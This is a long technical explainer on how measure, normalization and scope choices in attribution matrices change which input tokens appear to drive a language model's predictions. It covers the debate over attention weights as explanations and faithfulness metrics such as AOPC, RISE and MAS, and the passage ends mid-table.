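# How normalization choices in attribution matrices change conclusions about which tokens a language model used

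## Attention layers and the matrices drawn from them

An attribution matrix is a table of numbers in which the entry in row i and column j scores how much the j-th piece of a text influenced a language model's computation at the i-th piece. Researchers usually draw the table as a heatmap and use it to find out which parts of a prompt the model relied on. An analyst can get different tables from the same run of a model, depending on what they measure, what they divide it by and how much of the model they cover. These choices can change which piece of text ranks highest.

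Most such tables describe transformers, the network design behind most current language models, and they start from the transformer's attention layers.

### Tokens, hidden vectors and layers

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers called an embedding, which serves as the initial hidden vector at that position. Each layer then updates this vector. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden vector at the final position into one score (a logit) per vocabulary entry and computes the probabilities for the next token from these scores. In decoder-only transformers, the computation at position i can use only positions up to i.

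Each layer consists of an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feedforward block, which processes every position separately. The attention block contains multiple heads that work in parallel. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Mistral Large 2, a model with downloadable weights, has 88 layers of 96 heads each, or 8,448 heads in total, and hidden vectors of 12,288 numbers.

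### What one attention head computes

A head multiplies the vector $x_j$ at each position by three learned matrices. $W_Q$ produces a query $q_j$, $W_K$ a key $k_j$ and $W_V$ a value $v_j$. To compute its output at position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at every position up to i, divides each product by the square root of the head's dimension $d_h$, and applies the softmax function:

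$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{n \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_n / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

The results are the attention weights, which are never negative and sum to one for a given $i$. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds the products, and multiplies the total by an output matrix $W_O$, which maps it from the head's small dimension back to the full width of the hidden vector.

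Matrix multiplication is linear, so applying $W_O$ to every value vector before the addition gives the same result. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, used this rearrangement to write the head's output as

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, \tilde v_j, \qquad \tilde v_j = x_j W_V W_O$$

where $\tilde v_j$ is the projected value vector. (Some models add a constant to the value vector before the output matrix, and it then becomes part of $\tilde v_j$.) Each term of the sum belongs to exactly one position, which makes the formula a natural starting point for attribution.

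Each term is also the product of a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ and a vector $\tilde v_j$. Queries and keys set the weight, which determines how much a head takes from position j, and $W_V W_O$ determines what it takes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats these as separable operations. The weight depends on every position up to i, because all of them enter the denominator of the softmax, while the vector depends only on $x_j$. The formula therefore allows a large weight to multiply a vector close to zero.

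Software normally concatenates the outputs of all heads and multiplies the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own block of the matrix and adding the results. The attention block's output is therefore the sum of $\alpha_{ij}^{(h)} \tilde v_j^{(h)}$ over all heads $h$ and positions $j$.

### The residual stream and layer normalization

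Attention and feedforward blocks add their outputs to the hidden vector. The running total, called the residual stream, equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks at that position. The attention output $o_i$ is added to a vector that already holds much information about position i, so a matrix built from $o_i$ alone leaves that information out.

The $x_j$ in the head's formula is a rescaled copy of the residual stream. LayerNorm, which *Layer Normalization* (2016) introduced, subtracts from a vector z the mean $\mu$ of its entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned gain $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$:

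$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(z) = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(z) = \frac{z}{\mathrm{RMS}(z)} \odot \gamma$$

Here $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. Zhang and Sennrich (2019) introduced RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* as a simplification of LayerNorm. They suspected that LayerNorm worked because of the rescaling, not the subtraction of the mean, so they dropped the subtraction and divided by the root mean square of the entries. They measured comparable quality with 7% to 64% less running time. *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026) notes that most open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, including the Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

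The division complicates attribution because the divisor depends on the whole vector. Without the gain, RMSNorm turns the vector (3, 1) into about (1.34, 0.45). Normalizing its parts (3, 0) and (0, 1) separately and adding the results gives about (1.41, 1.41) instead. An analyst who wants to split a normalized vector into shares for its parts must therefore decide how to treat the divisor. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that LayerNorm becomes a linear map plus a constant if one treats its divisor, $\sigma$, as fixed.

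Models also differ in where they normalize. Of the 18 models in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), 16 normalize only the input of each block. The other two, both from Google's Gemma-2 family, also normalize the block's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the vector $o_i$ in the formula is not exactly what enters the stream.

All of this normalization happens inside the model, and changing it would change the predictions. An analyst who normalizes a finished attribution matrix changes only the values in that matrix.

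### Reading the matrix by row and by column

The table below is an invented attribution matrix for a three-token text, with the attention weights of one head as its entries.

| Position | The | cat | slept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | | |
| cat | 0.70 | 0.30 | |
| slept | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The upper right of the matrix is empty because no position can draw on later ones. Each row shows what the computation at one position drew on, and each column shows where one token's influence went. To find which words of a prompt led to the next token, a reader would look at the last row, since the model predicts from the last position.

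To rank tokens over a whole text, an analyst has to reduce each column to one number. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, average each column over the positions that can draw on the token, which gives 0.77, 0.30 and 0.10 here. Summing the entries instead gives 2.30, 0.60 and 0.10, which widens the lead of "The" over "cat" because earlier tokens have longer columns. With either method, part of that lead is an artifact, because the first position can draw only on "The" and softmax must assign it a weight of 1.00.

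Recurrent models such as Mamba have no attention weights, because they carry earlier text forward in a running state instead of comparing pairs of tokens. Unrolling that state into a sum over earlier tokens still gives a coefficient for every pair of positions. These coefficients form the implicit attention matrix, which resembles the matrix of weights from an attention layer.

### Measure, divisor and scope

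Analysts fill the table with several different quantities.

| Measure | Entry for token j at position i | Can it be negative? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | $\alpha_{ij}$ | No |
| Norm-based score | $\lVert \alpha_{ij} \tilde v_j \rVert$ | No |
| Contribution weight | $\langle o_i, \alpha_{ij} \tilde v_j \rangle / \lVert o_i \rVert^2$ | Yes |
| Effect of removal | output with token j minus output without it | Yes |

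The attention weight does not reflect the vector that it multiplies. The norm-based score, which Kobayashi and colleagues proposed, is the length of the weighted vector, regardless of its direction. Cunningham and Cirone's contribution weight is a projection that measures how far the token's vector points along the head's output, and it is negative when the vector points against that output. Ferrando and colleagues describe a variant that projects onto the direction of a particular vocabulary entry, which measures how much the token directly raised or lowered that entry's logit.

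A token can be removed in different ways, which may give different measures of how much it mattered. Deleting it from the input changes the softmax denominator and therefore the attention weights on all the remaining tokens. Cunningham and Cirone instead set the token's projected value vectors to zero, which leaves that layer's attention weights unchanged.

How to normalize the entries is a separate decision. Attention weights are already normalized, since softmax divides each row by its total, but the entries for real tokens can still sum to less than one. In OpenAI's GPT OSS models, as *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) explains, each head has an additional learned logit that can absorb part of the weight. Norm-based scores have no fixed total, and an analyst may leave them as they are or divide each row by its sum. For contribution weights, the total depends on which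 output the formula uses. If it uses the output of one head, each row sums to one within that head. If it uses the output of the whole attention block, the entries sum to one over all heads together, so a head that adds little has small entries throughout.

Some analysts also adjust the weights of particular tokens. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) uses attention weights to decide how much each token of a response should count in training. The method divides the weights by their sum over the response, because some of the model's attention went to the surrounding prompt. It then resets the weights of the first few tokens to the average, because those tokens drew heavy attention but were mostly stock opening phrases.

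Researchers often divide a whole matrix by a single number without saying so when they choose the color scale of a heatmap. Cunningham and Cirone draw attention weights on a scale from 0 to 1 and contribution weights on a scale from −0.01 to 0.15, so the top color stands for 1 in one heatmap and 0.15 in the one next to it.

A table's scope can be one head, one layer or the whole model. Making one table for every head of Mistral Large 2 would produce 8,448 tables for a single text. To get one table per layer, an analyst can average the heads' scores, or add the heads' vectors and measure the sum. Opposing vectors cancel only in the second method. A table for the whole model also requires combining layers. Analysts have good reason to try this because by the tenth layer, the vector at position j already contains information from earlier positions, so an entry in that layer's table links two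 positions but not necessarily the words at them. Ferrando and colleagues report that researchers have criticized attention rollout, the common way of combining layers, for its simplistic assumptions.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and conservation

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) illustrates the difference with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. An explanation that persuades the judge but misdescribes the model may be the worst outcome. Nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points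 out.

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) defines conservation as the requirement that the scores of the inputs sum to the output of the network, which can be checked by arithmetic. The requirement can also apply to a single layer or head. Attention weights sum to one rather than to the output being explained. The vectors $\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j$ add up to $o_i$, but their lengths generally do not add up to the length of $o_i$. For example, two opposite vectors of length 5 sum to zero, while their lengths sum to 10. Contribution weights satisfy conservation by construction because they are signed shares of the output.

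Two attributions of the same prediction can both satisfy conservation and still disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. A standard attribution method that compares the output with that of a baseline input assigns each input half the credit if the baseline is (0, 0), but assigns all of it to the second input if the baseline is (1, 0). In both cases the scores sum to the change in output. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They also cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. That comparison was not specific to attention matrices, but it gives an idea of how much reasonable methods can disagree.

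### A heatmap with one bright column

Cunningham and Cirone found a bright first column in heatmaps of attention weights from Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. On ordinary web text, the first token, typically a marker for the beginning of the text, received 0.708 of the attention on average, but its average contribution weight was 0.142. Someone who read only the attention heatmap would conclude that most positions drew mainly on a token with no content.

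The comparison is only approximate, because the attention figure is an average over heads, whereas the contribution figure is a share of the whole block's output, in which positive and negative contributions can cancel. The paper also prints identical figures for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which may be a copying error in one of the two rows. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the gap is smaller but in the same direction, with an attention figure of 0.632 and a contribution figure of 0.243. The model still needs the token. When Cunningham and Cirone shrank the token's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the model's predictions of the text became steadily worse.

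## The dispute over attention weights as explanations

The dispute over attention heatmaps began in 2019, and most of the early experiments used small text classifiers built on an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. A bidirectional LSTM reads a text in both directions and produces one hidden state per token. An attention layer then gives each hidden state a weight and passes the weighted sum to a final layer, which predicts a label such as "positive review". The attribution matrix for such a classifier has a single row because the model makes one prediction per text.

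### Comparing and replacing the weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, proposed that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a token's importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both properties on text classification, question answering and natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

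"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether attention weights rank tokens in the same order as two other measures. The gradient measures how much the output changes when a token's input changes slightly, and leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the token is removed. The paper compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of tokens in the same order and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs. In the bidirectional LSTM, the average correlation with attention ranged across datasets and labels from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out. A gradient correlation of 0.4, typical of the sentiment datasets, means that the two rankings agree on about 70% of pairs.

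The correlations between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 when Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes every token separately. They suspect that the LSTM lowers the correlations because its hidden state at one word can carry information from the whole text, so a weight on that state is not a weight on that word. Noise in the rankings from the many irrelevant tokens in a text, which they also considered, seems a less likely cause. It should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, but those two measures generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

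"Attention is not Explanation" also tested whether changing the attention weights changes the prediction. In the first test, the hidden states stayed fixed while the attention weights of each text were shuffled 100 times. The prediction often barely moved, even when one token had held most of the weight. In the second, an optimizer searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept a classifier's prediction within 0.01 of its original value. The difference was measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions with no overlap, and many texts came close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original heatmap highlighted "waste", but the optimizer found weights that highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction. Hospital records were an exception. When a model predicted from a discharge summary that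 a patient had diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in such summaries reveal the diagnosis.

### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether attention weights correctly rank the hidden states that enter the attention layer, not how those states relate to the words. They set chosen weights to zero, divided the remaining weights by their new total, and reran the final layer. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the largest leaves 0.6 and 0.4. This row normalization kept the summed vector from shrinking towards zero in a way that never happened during training.

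Removing the largest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, and when it did not, the two weights tended to be close in size. But both effects were often tiny. In classifiers that attend to whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per text, neither removal changed the predicted label for roughly 84% to 90% of test texts, depending on the dataset. Serrano and Smith think this is partly because texts contain redundant information. For example, several sentences in a question about sports may each reveal the topic.

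They then removed weights one at a time, from the top of a ranking down, until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Attention did better than a random order, but in 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, ranking by gradients needed fewer removals than ranking by attention on more than half of the texts. In all 16, gradients needed fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as they needed more. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight often worked slightly better still. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also reports that methods combining gradients with attention generally outperform attention alone.

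The number of removals needed to change the predicted label also depended on the encoder. It was far lower when each hidden state could draw only on its neighbors, and lower still when the model had no encoder, where attention ranked the tokens about as well as gradients did, or better. In a related result, *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) found that attention correlated more strongly with the importance of hidden states than with the importance of input tokens.

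### The reply: four tests of the premises

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights by hand, separately for each text, whereas a trained model computes them with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second does not refute the first. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) cites this argument to support using attention over the sentences of a legal case as a partial explanation, then checks how predictions change when the top-weighted sentences are removed.

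Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four experiments on binary classification, each directed at a different premise.

The shuffling test reveals little about attention as an explanation unless the classifier needs its attention layer. To check this, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same classifiers with all attention weights fixed at equal values. On two news datasets, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped both datasets.

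Whether replacement weights count as "very different" depends on how much the weights normally vary. "Attention is not not Explanation" reports retraining the classifier from eight random starting points and comparing the resulting weights. The weights stayed similar on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews. They varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes the optimizer's divergent weights less impressive there.

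Jain and Wallace had also treated the replacement weights as equally plausible explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested this by passing fixed weights to a simpler network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token without its neighbors. If the replacement weights identified important tokens as well as the originals did, the MLP should classify equally well with either set.

The remaining premise was that weights found separately for each text represent something a model could have learned. To test it they trained a complete second model, the adversary, to match the original's predictions while moving its attention away from the original's. For each text it minimized

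$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where TVD is the distance between the predictions of adversary and original, KL is the divergence between their attention weights, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on changing the attention. The table gives F1 scores for the MLP test, with the original LSTM classifiers for comparison. Diabetes and Anemia are sets of hospital records, and IMDb is a set of full-length film reviews.

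| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| MLP, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| MLP, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| MLP, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| MLP, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

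On all four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found adversaries that scored about as well as the original models even though their attention diverged by at least 0.4 on average. One IMDb adversary reached an F1 of 0.905 with a divergence of 0.615. This partly confirms Jain and Wallace's claim, though for the same loss of prediction accuracy, the trained adversaries could not diverge as far as the weights that the optimizer had found separately for each text.

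The weights in the last row of the table came from the same IMDb adversary, and the MLP did much worse with them than with equal weights. The Diabetes figure is harder to interpret because the Diabetes adversary was a poor classifier, with an F1 of 0.690. On Anemia, the adversary's attention stayed closer to the original.

Neither test settles whether the original weights are faithful. The MLP result means that the LSTM's weights contain useful information about which words matter for the task, but the LSTM may still have relied on something else. An adversary is a different model and may compute its predictions differently. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that the adversaries are a reason for caution about treating attention as the only faithful explanation.

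The answer also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training such adversaries failed to produce different weights for question answering and natural language inference. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar pattern in a 2019 comparison by Vashishth and colleagues. Changing the weights significantly degraded performance on tasks that involve two texts, such as translation, whereas in single-text classification the attention layer worked more like a simple gate. The early dispute therefore concentrated on tasks in which attention mattered least.

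### Different weights, identical output

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that whenever a text is long enough, a transformer's attention head has alternative attention weights that produce exactly the same output.

Suppose a head attends to $n$ tokens, and let the rows of a matrix $T$ be their projected value vectors. If $a$ is the row of attention weights, the head's output is $aT$. Every projected value vector has passed through the head's value dimension $d_v$, so $T$ has at most $d_v$ independent rows. When $n > d_v$, some rows are therefore combinations of others, and non-zero vectors $\tilde a$ exist for which $\tilde a T = 0$. These vectors make up the left null space of $T$, which has at least $n - d_v$ dimensions. Adding any of them to the weights leaves the output unchanged:

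$$(a + \tilde a)\,T = aT$$

The new weights should also be non-negative and sum to one, like the output of a softmax. They sum to one only if the entries of $\tilde a$ sum to zero. This constraint removes at most one more dimension from the solution space, so solutions are certain to exist once $n > d_v + 1$. The new weights stay non-negative if $\tilde a$ is small enough, because the original softmax weights are all above zero. Brunner and colleagues point out that when nearly all the weight is on one token, there may be very little room to change the weights.

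Mistral Large 2 divides its hidden vector into 128 numbers per head. At the end of a 10,000-token prompt, each head's attention weights could therefore vary in at least 9,871 independent directions without changing the head's output.

To remove this ambiguity, Brunner and colleagues split the weights into a part inside the left null space and a part perpendicular to it. They call the perpendicular part effective attention:

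$$a^{\perp} = a - \mathrm{Projection}_{\mathrm{LN}(T)}(a)$$

Here $\mathrm{LN}(T)$ is the left null space. Effective attention gives the same output as the raw weights, but its entries can be negative and need not sum to one. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant that removes only null-space components whose entries sum to zero, so each row still sums to one. In the invented example below, three tokens have one-dimensional value vectors, and every row of weights gives the output 2.

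| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| Attention weights | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Alternative weights | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Effective attention | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Variant with fixed row sum | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Token 2 ranks first by attention weight, token 3 ranks first by effective attention, and all three tokens tie under the variant with a fixed sum. Requiring a row to sum to one has changed the top token.

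Brunner and colleagues tested effective attention on BERT, an earlier Google transformer with 64 numbers per head. Effective attention equaled the raw weights for texts shorter than 64 tokens, but for longer texts the two became less correlated as length increased. In BERT's middle layers, raw attention peaked on the marker that separates two passages of text, but effective attention did not. Norm-based scores also correct for the vectors that the weights multiply, but they use a different calculation.

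The proof is sound, but it bears less directly on faithfulness. A head computes exactly one set of weights for any given text, and the theorem shows only that nobody could recover them from the output. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds to the definition the condition that the alternative weights must also be obtainable from the computation that produces a head's weights. This resembles the objection to the weights that Jain and Wallace altered by hand.

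Effective attention can also misrepresent which tokens a head used. It is the shortest vector of weights that reproduces the head's output, so it depends on the raw weights only through that output. Two tokens with identical value vectors therefore receive equal effective attention, even if almost all the raw weight was on one of them.

### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned why researchers were trying to rescue attention at all. Most papers in the dispute wanted to know which input tokens mattered most to a prediction, and the implied reader was a model developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Saliency methods exist for that purpose. One of them multiplies the gradient at a token's embedding by the embedding itself:

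$$s_j = \nabla_{x_j} f(x) \cdot x_j$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input turns a measure of sensitivity into a measure of contribution. If a model computes $5x_1 + x_2$ with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 2$, its output is more sensitive to $x_1$, because the gradient is 5 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. But $x_2$ contributes 2 to the output and $x_1$ only 0.5.

Saliency methods typically follow the whole computation from the embeddings to the prediction, whereas an attention weight describes one step in the middle, after earlier steps may have mixed information from different tokens. Bastings and Filippova also found it ironic to judge attention by its agreement with gradients when one could use the gradients directly. They rejected convenience as a reason to use attention, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. They added that developers can train a model so that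 its attention weights hide the tokens on which its predictions depend.

They did not present saliency as a full solution. Blanking out a word can create an input unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may drop only because the input is unusual. Deletion tests have the same problem. Some saliency methods have also given unreliable results, and one score per token cannot show how tokens interact. They still thought attention was worth studying to learn what individual heads do.

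Lower memory use and faster computation remain arguments for using attention to explain large models. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, score tokens by how consistently they receive the maximum attention across layers. They report faithfulness comparable to that of more complex techniques, with 22% less GPU memory and 30% lower latency. Because their score combines many layers, this result does not show that the raw weights of any one layer are a faithful explanation.

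Bibal and colleagues answered that attention would be useful as an explanation if it could serve as one, since it is already part of the model, and that the dispute had led researchers to develop better methods. Their survey also casts doubt on the correlation test, the part of the original paper that both sides had accepted. According to the survey, *Order in the Court* (2021) compared attention with five other explanation methods, found only slight agreement among all six, and concluded that agreement should not be a criterion. Jain and Wallace had warned against treating gradients as ground truth, and a low correlation between two methods does not show which one is wrong.

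### Tests on generative language models

The survey's table lists 28 works, and GPT-2 is the only decoder-only language model in it. Several experiments from 2026 examine decoder-only models, though none repeats the 2019 designs exactly.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) made models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation by adding a constant to those tokens' scores before the softmax. The later layers responded to the change, which avoids part of the objection to editing weights in isolation. The largest constant, 2, multiplies a token's exponentiated score by about 7.4 before the softmax divides by the row total. After that division, the measured attention to these tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in Llama-3.2-1B.

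The effect on performance was null in GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama, mixed in OPT, and possibly harmful in the 3-billion-parameter Llama, for which Dangal and Shakya had only two runs. They conclude that these tokens contribute through the content of their hidden states, not through the amount of attention they receive. But they confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions away, while the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. The experiment also changed attention in all heads at once, so it cannot rule out that attention matters in particular heads.

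Two other studies compare attention with behavior without altering the attention weights. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined what happens when a language model is told not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, the share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it complied. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) inserted five types of message into a model's context. The type that received the most attention had no effect on behavior, and the only effective type ranked third in attention. That comparison covers 36 matched cases and a single layer. Both studies average over heads, which could hide a few heads whose attention tracks the outcome.

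### What remains of the raw weight

Few participants in the dispute would now defend reading a row of raw attention weights as a ranking of the input tokens by importance. The weights still carry some information about importance. The largest one usually matters more than a random one, and in models without an encoder the weights ranked tokens about as well as gradients did. Much of the error seems to arise because each hidden state already mixes information from several tokens before the attention layer weighs it. Transformers repeat this mixing in every layer, so the error is probably worse in them.

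The LSTM experiments favored attention in one respect, because everything those classifiers learned from the text reached the final layer through the weighted sum. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries information past each attention block. The 2019 papers compared raw weights with gradients and removals, but not with the weights multiplied by the length of their value vectors, so their results cannot separate errors caused by mixing from errors caused by ignoring the value vectors. The decision-flip test is also hard to apply to language models, as Serrano and Smith acknowledged, because almost any change can flip the top choice when the model chooses the next token from a whole vocabulary.

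## Testing whether a token ranking is faithful

Counting the token removals needed to change the top choice works poorly for language models, so most current tests fix the output, either a label or a whole written response, and measure how far its probability falls as tokens are removed from the input. Other tests compare the ranking with evidence whose location the researcher already knows.

### Removing the top tokens or keeping only them

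DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two measures that many later studies use. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that a model gives to its original prediction on text $x$, and let $R$ be the set of tokens that an attribution method ranks highest. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(R)$$

where $x \setminus R$ is the text without those tokens and $m(R)$ is the probability when the model sees only those tokens. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing tokens that the model relied on should lower the probability. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because it measures what the model loses when it has nothing but the top tokens.

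When a text repeats its evidence, a ranking can score well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness, because sufficiency requires only enough evidence to support the prediction, while comprehensiveness requires all of it. Suppose a film review contains two equally clear verdicts, and either one is enough for the model's prediction. A ranking that picks out just the first verdict gets a perfect sufficiency of 0, but its comprehensiveness is also 0, because the second verdict still supports the prediction when the first is removed.

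Both results depend on how many tokens count as "top". DeYoung and colleagues therefore average over several cutoffs, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%. They call this average the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), after the curve that shows the probability falling as tokens disappear. Another common version removes all $N$ tokens one at a time:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[m(x) - m(x \setminus R_k)\right]$$

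Here $R_k$ contains the first $k$ tokens in the order of removal. Removing tokens from the top of the ranking first gives comprehensiveness, and removing them from the bottom first gives sufficiency. AOPC uses only the order of the attributions, so dividing a row of an attribution matrix by a positive number does not change the row's AOPC.

### Deletion scores: RISE and MAS

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used the area under a similar curve to test explanations of image classifiers. They removed pixels from most to least important, so a small area meant an early, steep drop. They also ran the reverse test, in which they added the most important pixels to a blurred image first and a larger area was better. RISE was the name of their attribution method, but studies of language models now use the name for the deletion score.

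Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, apply the deletion score to written responses. They replace prompt tokens with an end-of-sequence marker in 20 steps, starting with the highest-ranked, and after each step they compute the log-probability $F_k$ of the same stored response. They then rescale the results so that the curve starts at 1 and ends at 0:

$$\rho_k = \frac{F_k - F_{20}}{F_0 - F_{20}}$$

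RISE is the area under this curve. Liang and colleagues do not let the curve rise after it falls, so a later deletion that makes the response more likely does not affect the score.

Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) also tests the sizes of the scores. *FRInGe* (2026) describes it as a check on whether attribution magnitudes, and not only their order, match the change in the model's confidence. If $d_k$ is the share of all positive attribution that belongs to the tokens still present, MAS is the area under

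$$\rho_k + |\rho_k - d_k|$$

after clipping the values at 1 and rescaling the curve. Lower is better. For example, suppose that deleting the top token lowers $\rho$ from 1 to 0.2. A method that gave this token 80% of the attribution has $d = 0.2$ and pays no penalty. A method that gave it 30% has $d = 0.7$, which raises its value at that step from 0.2 to 0.7. If both methods rank the tokens identically, their RISE scores are equal. A common divisor cancels out of $d_k$, but squaring the scores would change MAS without changing RISE.

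*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which deals with images, explains that deletion favors maps concentrated on a few regions, while insertion favors more spread-out maps. Some studies therefore report both, as *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) does for models that process images and text.

### Recovering known evidence

In "needle in a haystack" tasks, researchers insert sentences containing the answer into a long text and check whether an attribution method finds them. Recall is the share of evidence tokens that the method ranks within a fixed number of top tokens, regardless of their order within that limit. Liang and colleagues set the limit at 10% of the eligible tokens on needle tasks but up to 30% on tasks that require following a chain of variable assignments, so recall on different tasks is not directly comparable.

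Average precision needs no budget and is higher when evidence ranks near the top. At each evidence token in the ranking, we calculate what fraction of the tokens up to and including it are evidence, and we then average these fractions. *NormXLogit* (2024) gives the example "Karla thinks about it", in which only "Karla" determines whether the verb should be "thinks" or "think". If a method gives "Karla" 0.3, "about" 0.5 and the other two words 0.1 each, "Karla" ranks second and the average precision is 0.5. The paper also adds up the scores on the evidence, which gives 0.3. Doubling every score would double that sum but leave average precision unchanged, so the sum compares methods fairly only if they all normalize their scores in the same way.

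Alignment error rate comes from machine translation, where people mark which source word corresponds to each translated word. They divide the links into sure ones, $S$, and possible ones, $P$, which include the sure ones. For a method that proposes the links $A$,

$$\mathrm{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Suppose there are four sure links and a method proposes five links, of which three are sure and one more is possible. The error rate is then $1 - (3 + 4)/(5 + 4)$, or about 0.22. Researchers usually obtain the proposed links $A$ from an attribution matrix by linking each output word to the highest-scoring source word in its row, so the error rate depends only on which word ranks first in each row.

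### Every model has its own range of scores

A perfect ranking can get an imperfect AOPC. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with four small models. Each takes four inputs, all equal to 1, and outputs 1.

| Model | Output | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| B | $0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
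| C | $0.7(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$ | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| D | $0.7(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)$ | 0.65 | 0.925 |

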